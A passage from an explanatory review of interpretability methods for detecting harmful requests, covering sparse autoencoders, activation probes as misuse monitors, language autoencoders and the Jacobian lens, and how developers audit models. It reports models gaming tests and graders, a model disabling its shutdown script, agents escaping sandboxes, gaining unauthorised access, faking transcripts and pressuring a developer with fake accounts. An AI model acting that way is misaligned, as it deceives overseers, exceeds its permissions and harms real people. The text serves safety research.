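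Smith and colleagues then trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, which combine all its features. Compared with probes on the original activations, these probes' AUROC was less than 0.002 lower on the training data and ordinary test data, but 0.048 lower on the new data. If the original probes scored 0.999, the larger drop would raise the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a harmful one from about 0.1% to about 5%. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mostly on unfamiliar prompts.

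The linear probe was already nearly perfect, so this test could only show whether features would match it. The test also covers only one layer of one model. The linear probe also had some help from the SAE. In an early version of the data, one of the best SAE features for separating the two groups was one that responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, a linear probe would presumably have learned them.

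The paper offers several explanations for the result and suggests that a mixture of them is responsible. The model itself may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts poorly or missed some. It may also represent misleading cues as neatly as real ones, in which case a sparse probe would be no more likely to use the real ones.

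Other comparisons had mostly similar results. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks. According to Smith and colleagues, SAE probes won only rarely, when many labels were wrong or perhaps when there was little data. They did better on simple tasks where one feature was highly relevant. In a dataset about grammar, a single feature was about as accurate as the dataset's own labels, which contained many errors. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that people can discover misleading cues without an SAE, by reading the ordinary texts to which a linear probe gives the highest scores. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

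Results like these, along with known defects such as absorption, are why the Google DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority.

### Is detection a fair test of an SAE?

One objection is that SAEs are the wrong tool for detecting harmful intent, because a researcher with labelled examples already knows what to look for, whereas an SAE can find things that nobody thought to label. The team agreed that discovery remains promising. But researchers had also hoped that SAEs would represent a model's concepts crisply and completely, and the team thought an SAE that did so should have done better on a concept as important as harmful intent.

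The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise better, because the experiment tests whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts. Smith and colleagues partly conceded this, as they had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new data. In the discussion, they replied that the gap still counts against SAEs if people want to justify them by their usefulness.

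Marks considers it a fairer test to have a person read the features and remove those that shouldn't matter. This could help a developer who knows about a misleading cue but has no data without it. Another participant asked whether developers would often be in that position, since they could put the same effort into collecting better data. Bricken and colleagues removed the feature for academic formatting and retrained the classifier, and scores fell on several of their test sets. Those sets contained the same misleading correlation, so a classifier that stopped using it looked worse.

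Another comment on the study concerns the labels. The model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the benchmark's. A linear probe learns the benchmark's concept, which is what a developer wants for detecting harmful prompts. The model's concept would be more useful for predicting what the model will do, so the commenter suggested having the classifiers predict whether the model will refuse. That would be a better test for understanding refusals.

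### Single neurons as detectors

Linear probes need labelled examples, which may not exist for a new kind of harm. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested detectors that need neither labels nor an SAE. Either a simple similarity search or an AI agent selected individual MLP neurons in open-weight models, based on what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output.

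These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So they could be a reasonable stopgap until there are enough labelled examples to train a probe.

Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so it may seem surprising that they work as detectors at all. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), argues that neurons look more consistent when researchers examine what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". In the cases sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This consistency doesn't fully solve the problem for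 detection, since a hacking detector based on that neuron would also fire on the Gospel prompt.

### Probes as safeguards

Developers have built activation probes to monitor their own models for misuse. A probe reuses numbers that the model already computes, so it needs far less computation than having a second language model read every conversation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* better performance than language-model classifiers at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

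Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe for Beam, a model from the developer Reflection AI, and compare its design with others:

| Developer | What reads each token | How the probe combines tokens | Training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A linear probe | Running average | One per turn |
| Google | A small neural network | Attention over stretches of text, then the highest score | One per conversation |
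| OpenAI | A small neural network | Attention that discounts older tokens | One per turn |
| Reflection AI | A small neural network | A memory updated at every token | One per request, action or explanation |

None of these designs uses SAE features. Most are no longer purely linear, but they are still tiny. Reflection AI's probe has about 350,000 parameters and takes its input from a single layer.

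Alfano and colleagues trained it on more than a million labelled passages, mostly from long sessions in which the model used tools. They set the thresholds so that at most 1% or 5% of harmless validation sessions would trigger an alert. For comparison, they tested a probe without a memory, and the language model Kimi K3, which read the text one passage at a time:

| Detector | Harmful passages caught, 1% setting | Harmful passages caught, 5% setting | Harmless passages flagged, 5% setting |
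|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI's probe | 65.0% | 93.1% | 10.8% |
| Probe without a memory | 50.3% | 83.3% | 8.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 27.7% | 72.7% | 7.2% |

The probe caught the most harmful passages, but it also flagged the most passages labeled harmless. Some of those flags may be correct, because the labels came from an AI judge, and when the researchers read the flagged passages from harmful sessions, many seemed harmful after all. Kimi K3 was also at a disadvantage, because it is a general-purpose model and had one attempt per passage, while the probe was trained for the task.

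The probe compared less favourably on other kinds of data. At the 5% setting, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while three language-model classifiers flagged 0% to 0.09%. On single requests about cybersecurity, those classifiers caught more of the harmful ones when few false alarms were acceptable.

With 64 people using Beam at once, the probe reduced the model's output by 0.6% when it ran on an extra graphics processor and by 4.8% when it shared one with the model. Sharing also raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

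When misuse is rare, most alerts can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. At the 5% setting, the probe caught 94.1% of harmful test sessions and flagged 5.44% of harmless ones. If one session in a thousand were harmful, then out of a million sessions the probe would flag 941 harmful ones and about 54,300 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of alerts would be correct. The harmless test sessions were deliberately difficult, but even at the 0.56% false-alarm rate for coding sessions, only about 14% of alerts would be correct. Developers therefore often use a probe as a first stage, because it takes little compute, and send what it flags to a more accurate language model. At the 5% setting, that model would have to read only about one session in 18.

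### Detecting harm is not the same as acting on it

A monitor that only recognises bad intent would flag harmful requests even when the model refused them, so Alfano and colleagues scored requests and replies separately. At the 1% setting, their probe caught 71.4% of harmful requests but only 62.3% of harmful assistance. In a matched comparison, a probe trained with one label per conversation was slightly better than one trained on labelled passages at telling which conversations contained harm, but much worse at finding where. For locating harmful assistance, the first probe scored 0.61 and the second 0.86, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

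A good detector provides even less evidence about why the model refuses or complies. Smith and colleagues labelled prompts as harmful whether or not the model refused them, and their probe remained almost perfect when jailbreaks were attached. So even when one of these jailbreaks made the model comply, the activations usually still contained the information that the request was harmful.

The direction a probe learns may also have little to do with the model's own processing. For instance, a probe could pick up something like the disconnected number in the earlier patching example, which later layers ignore. One commenter on the Google DeepMind results recalled earlier experiments in which linear probes classified well, but steering or ablating along their directions didn't work. Directions computed from the difference between two averages worked both for classification and for steering or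 ablation.

This hardly matters for a safeguard, because when the probe flags a request, the developer's software can block a reply that the model would otherwise give. But the model may still answer the harmful requests that the service blocks if someone runs it without the probe.

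## How do developers use these tools on the models they release?

Before releasing a model, developers study its internals to decide how far they can trust its test results. After release, they use activation probes to watch for misuse and study the internals to explain problems. The most detailed public accounts come from Anthropic, and few of them concern harmful requests. Anthropic's studies of refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including its work on harm pressure, came after that model's release. Its system cards, which report a new model's abilities and risks, include analyses of the model's internals, but these deal mostly with other behaviour, especially whether the model can detect that it is being tested.

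### When a model recognises the test

According to *AI safety at the frontier* (2025), a research newsletter, audits based on mechanistic interpretability first appeared in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explains that this wasn't good news, because Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

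Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better at this than an ordinary steering vector.

The 8% isn't the model's true rate, because the steering only partly removed the awareness, and the rate without any awareness could be higher. Steering can also disturb a model in unrelated ways, as it did to Phi-3 Mini's maths, so some of the misbehaviour could be a side effect. But the auditors mainly needed to know whether to believe the 0%, and the result was a strong reason to doubt it.

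Refusal tests could have the same weakness. A model that recognises a standard set of harmful requests might refuse them more reliably than similar requests from real users. Researchers could check for this with little effort by subtracting the evaluation-awareness direction during a refusal test. They would also need to subtract random directions of the same size for comparison.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, has a separate section for white-box analyses, which use the model's internals. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online guide to the card, describes an SAE that Anthropic trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. Anthropic used a snapshot of the model from post-training so the SAE could capture features absent from the base model. Its feature labels included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt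 and shame over moral wrongdoing".

*Section 4b*, another page of the guide, describes how Anthropic used such features during reinforcement learning. An automated pipeline regularly sampled transcripts and checked them for features linked to deception, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that Anthropic also looked for evaluation awareness that the model hadn't put into words, then suppressed it to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

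This use of SAEs is broader than tracing one refusal, and it depends more on accurate labels. A feature that fires on any mention of bombs would flag many innocent transcripts for review, and no feature would flag a kind of deception that lacks its own.

Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes coding tasks where a model could easily game its grader. In about 24% of training episodes, the model's internals showed awareness of being graded, and the summary puts the actively exploitative share at 6%. Reading transcripts would mostly have missed this awareness, because the model almost never wrote it down. It affected how the model presented its work, for instance with more hedging, but not the code itself.

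The summary in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reports behavioural tests for harmful inputs. Mythos 5 got the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The score doesn't show whether the model recognised the instructions as an attack or ignored them for some other reason.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

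Some of these audits used a newer method that replaces lists of features with written descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn an activation h into a short text, and the other learns to turn the text back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises the average of

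‖h − ĥ‖²

This is the reconstruction loss of an SAE, except that the information has to pass through words instead of a few active features. The trained versions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Researchers used the method to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. It still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne". They used the descriptions to find faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

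The training data is strong evidence because anyone with access can check it without trusting the descriptions. The descriptions can be wrong because the training loss doesn't require them to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they often get the theme right but the details wrong. For example, a description might mention a king who doesn't appear in a passage about a dynasty. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

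A description that got only the theme right would be a serious problem for harmful requests. For example, a description that mentioned "dangerous household chemicals" would fit both a request to make gas from bleach and ammonia and a question about how to avoid making it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does next. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that would normally end in "rabbit", they changed the rabbit references in the description of its activation to mouse references. They converted both the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's residual stream. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is causal but imperfect evidence that the description had captured a planned rhyme.

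### The Jacobian lens

Another new method gives a ranked list of words for each activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from 2026, calls it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. At each layer, the researchers compute

J = average of (change in the final layer / small change in this layer)

over the tokens of 1,000 prompts, counting effects on the same token and on later ones. J is a table with one row and one column for each number in the residual stream. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and apply the step that the model normally uses to turn its final layer into scores for words. The top words are those that the activation would tend to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts.

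The attribution scores in earlier sections also use gradients, but on one prompt at a time. Averaging across prompts matters because a direction can affect a word's score in one context but not in others. Suppose direction A raises the score of "danger" by 3 on one of ten prompts and has no effect on the others, while direction B raises it by 1 on all ten. The averages are 0.3 and 1, so the lens associates "danger" more strongly with B.

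| Method | What researchers read | What they have to do first | One weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Active features | Train the SAE and label its features | Some concepts have no feature |
| Natural language autoencoder | A short description | Train two copies of the model | Some details are invented |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of words | Average gradients over many prompts | It misses concepts that need more than one token |

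In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed the model internally flagging suspicious search results as a prompt injection. The paper also compares a model before and after post-training. After post-training, words that express safety concerns appear in the lens while the model is still reading the user's message. This fits evidence that other models register harm before they begin to refuse. On its own, though, a word in the lens is only correlational evidence.

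The lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model seemed to recognise an alignment test. In some of these tests, Anthropic's researchers removed those representations, which could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

The lens doesn't replace circuit tracing. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that the lens finds the variables in a computation but reveals little about how the model computes them. The lens is also noisy in roughly the first third of a model's layers. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the J-lens with the older logit lens, which applies the model's final step to earlier layers without correction. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These models are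 much smaller than Sonnet 4.5, so the result may not apply to it, but it is a good reason to test the lens on each new model before relying on it.

In October 2026, Anthropic published an improved version, the J++ lens. Some tokens contribute very noisy gradients to the average, so the new version groups similar activations, computes a separate table for each group and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, it mostly discards the groups that produce poor readings.

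### Investigating incidents

Researchers also examine a model's internals to investigate what it has already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected.

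To look for further cases, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million matches. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Internal methods could not easily replace a text search like this, but the transcripts do not settle whether a model still believed it was in a simulation when it acted.

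There is similar uncertainty about Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the model took actions outside the exercise's scope that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

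Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models had noticed they were being evaluated. Counting bad actions can't settle this, because either cause would reduce their number. Suppressing the newer models' evaluation awareness, as Lindsey's team did with Sonnet 4.5, would be a more direct test.

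In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation, in which the investigators had only text to examine. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had successfully faked parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better fakes.

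Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Any regulator or outside evaluator who wants evidence from a model's internals needs the developer to keep the model available and give them access.

The incident is a weaker argument for reading a model's internals than it may seem, because nobody had switched on a safeguard that takes fewer resources. OpenAI says that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running.

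### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had moved away from its original goal of fully understanding a model by splitting it into readable parts and describing how they interact. That goal motivated most of the work on SAEs and attribution graphs in earlier sections. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team concentrates on monitoring misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and how their training generalises.

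Part of the reason is that written reasoning may be becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also points to the growing number of incidents. Investigations often depend on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in the context drove its decision.

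The change should help with harmful requests by improving internal monitoring, since a monitor that only reads text would miss a harmful plan that a model worked out without writing it down. But internal monitoring can work without explaining how recognising harm leads to a refusal, which is the kind of question that full reverse-engineering was meant to answer.

### The argument over full reverse-engineering

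Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers choose a proxy task, which is measurable on today's models and tracks progress towards a real safety goal, and use the simplest method that works. The team had spent much of 2024 reducing SAEs' reconstruction error, but in hindsight it couldn't say what the reductions meant, because nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. It learned far more from tests such as detecting harmful intent, where a linear probe outperformed SAEs.

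In one of its examples, researchers studied Gemini 2.5 Pro without examining its internals. The model sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. An attribution graph would have taken much more work and might not have explained the behaviour as well.

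The team accepts that the most important discoveries might come from undirected research, and it doesn't claim that ambitious reverse-engineering is useless. Its members disagree about how much undirected research to do, but they think curiosity already draws too many researchers to it. Nanda is more pessimistic about what full understanding could deliver. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he doesn't see a realistic world in which researchers understand models well enough to give robust guarantees.

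One commenter on the DeepMind piece criticized the change, arguing that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's work would change the world, and that asking for results within ten years steers people away from such work. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods require more resources than simple ones, so if everyone judges them on the same practical tests, only work that improves the score will survive, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding.

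The results on harmful intent give this objection some support. Anyone who judged the methods only by their scores on that task would have kept the linear probe, dropped the sparse autoencoder and learned nothing more about why the model refuses.

But a proxy task can also measure understanding. Nanda's team suggests using an explanation to make a prediction, then testing the prediction. The team also cites a study in which some researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. For refusals, the task could be to predict which harmless requests that resemble harmful ones a model will refuse, by examining its internals without seeing its replies. Better tasks would settle part of the dispute, but people would still disagree about how much effort to put into research that nobody yet knows how to test.

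*Balancing rigor and utility*, which broadly agrees with DeepMind, asks how a researcher would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. In Sonnet 4.5's tests, for example, the score kept improving after it had stopped measuring alignment. Anthropic's team noticed because 0% looked too good, and they might not have investigated a less striking number.

### What a clean result is worth

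Developers sometimes justify releasing a model with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument could include results from examining the model's internals, whether those results reveal a problem that other tests missed or show no sign of one.

A discovery is much stronger evidence than a clean result, partly because researchers can check it by other means. For example, they could check whether the faulty translations were in Opus 4.6's training data. A clean result provides no specific finding to check, which adds to the doubts Lindsey and colleagues expressed about such results in 2025.

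A clean result should count for more when the tools can find a larger share of flaws. Suppose, as before, that a model has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw and that the tools never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to 1% if the tools find about 91% of such flaws, but only to 5.3% if they find half.

Combining methods helps if they miss different flaws. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that safety needs a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. Suppose two tools each find half of all flaws, independently of each other. If neither finds anything, a 10% chance of a flaw falls to 2.7%. If they miss the same flaws, it falls only to 5.3%, the same as with one tool. SAEs, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens all read the residual stream, often at similar depths, so they probably miss some of the same flaws. A behavioural test is more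 likely to miss different ones.

Researchers can estimate a tool's detection rate by planting flaws in a model and seeing whether auditors find them. In one such test, AI agents with natural language autoencoders were better than agents without them at finding the root cause of a model's planted misalignment, and could find it without seeing the training data responsible. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the estimated rate is probably too high.

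To test whether auditors can tell why a model refuses, a developer could train several versions of it to refuse because of a surface cue, such as the phrase "step-by-step instructions", and mix them with versions that respond to the harm itself. Auditors would then sort the versions using only their internals. The share they sorted incorrectly would be a measured error rate that the developer could cite in a safety case, but only for judgments about why a model refuses.
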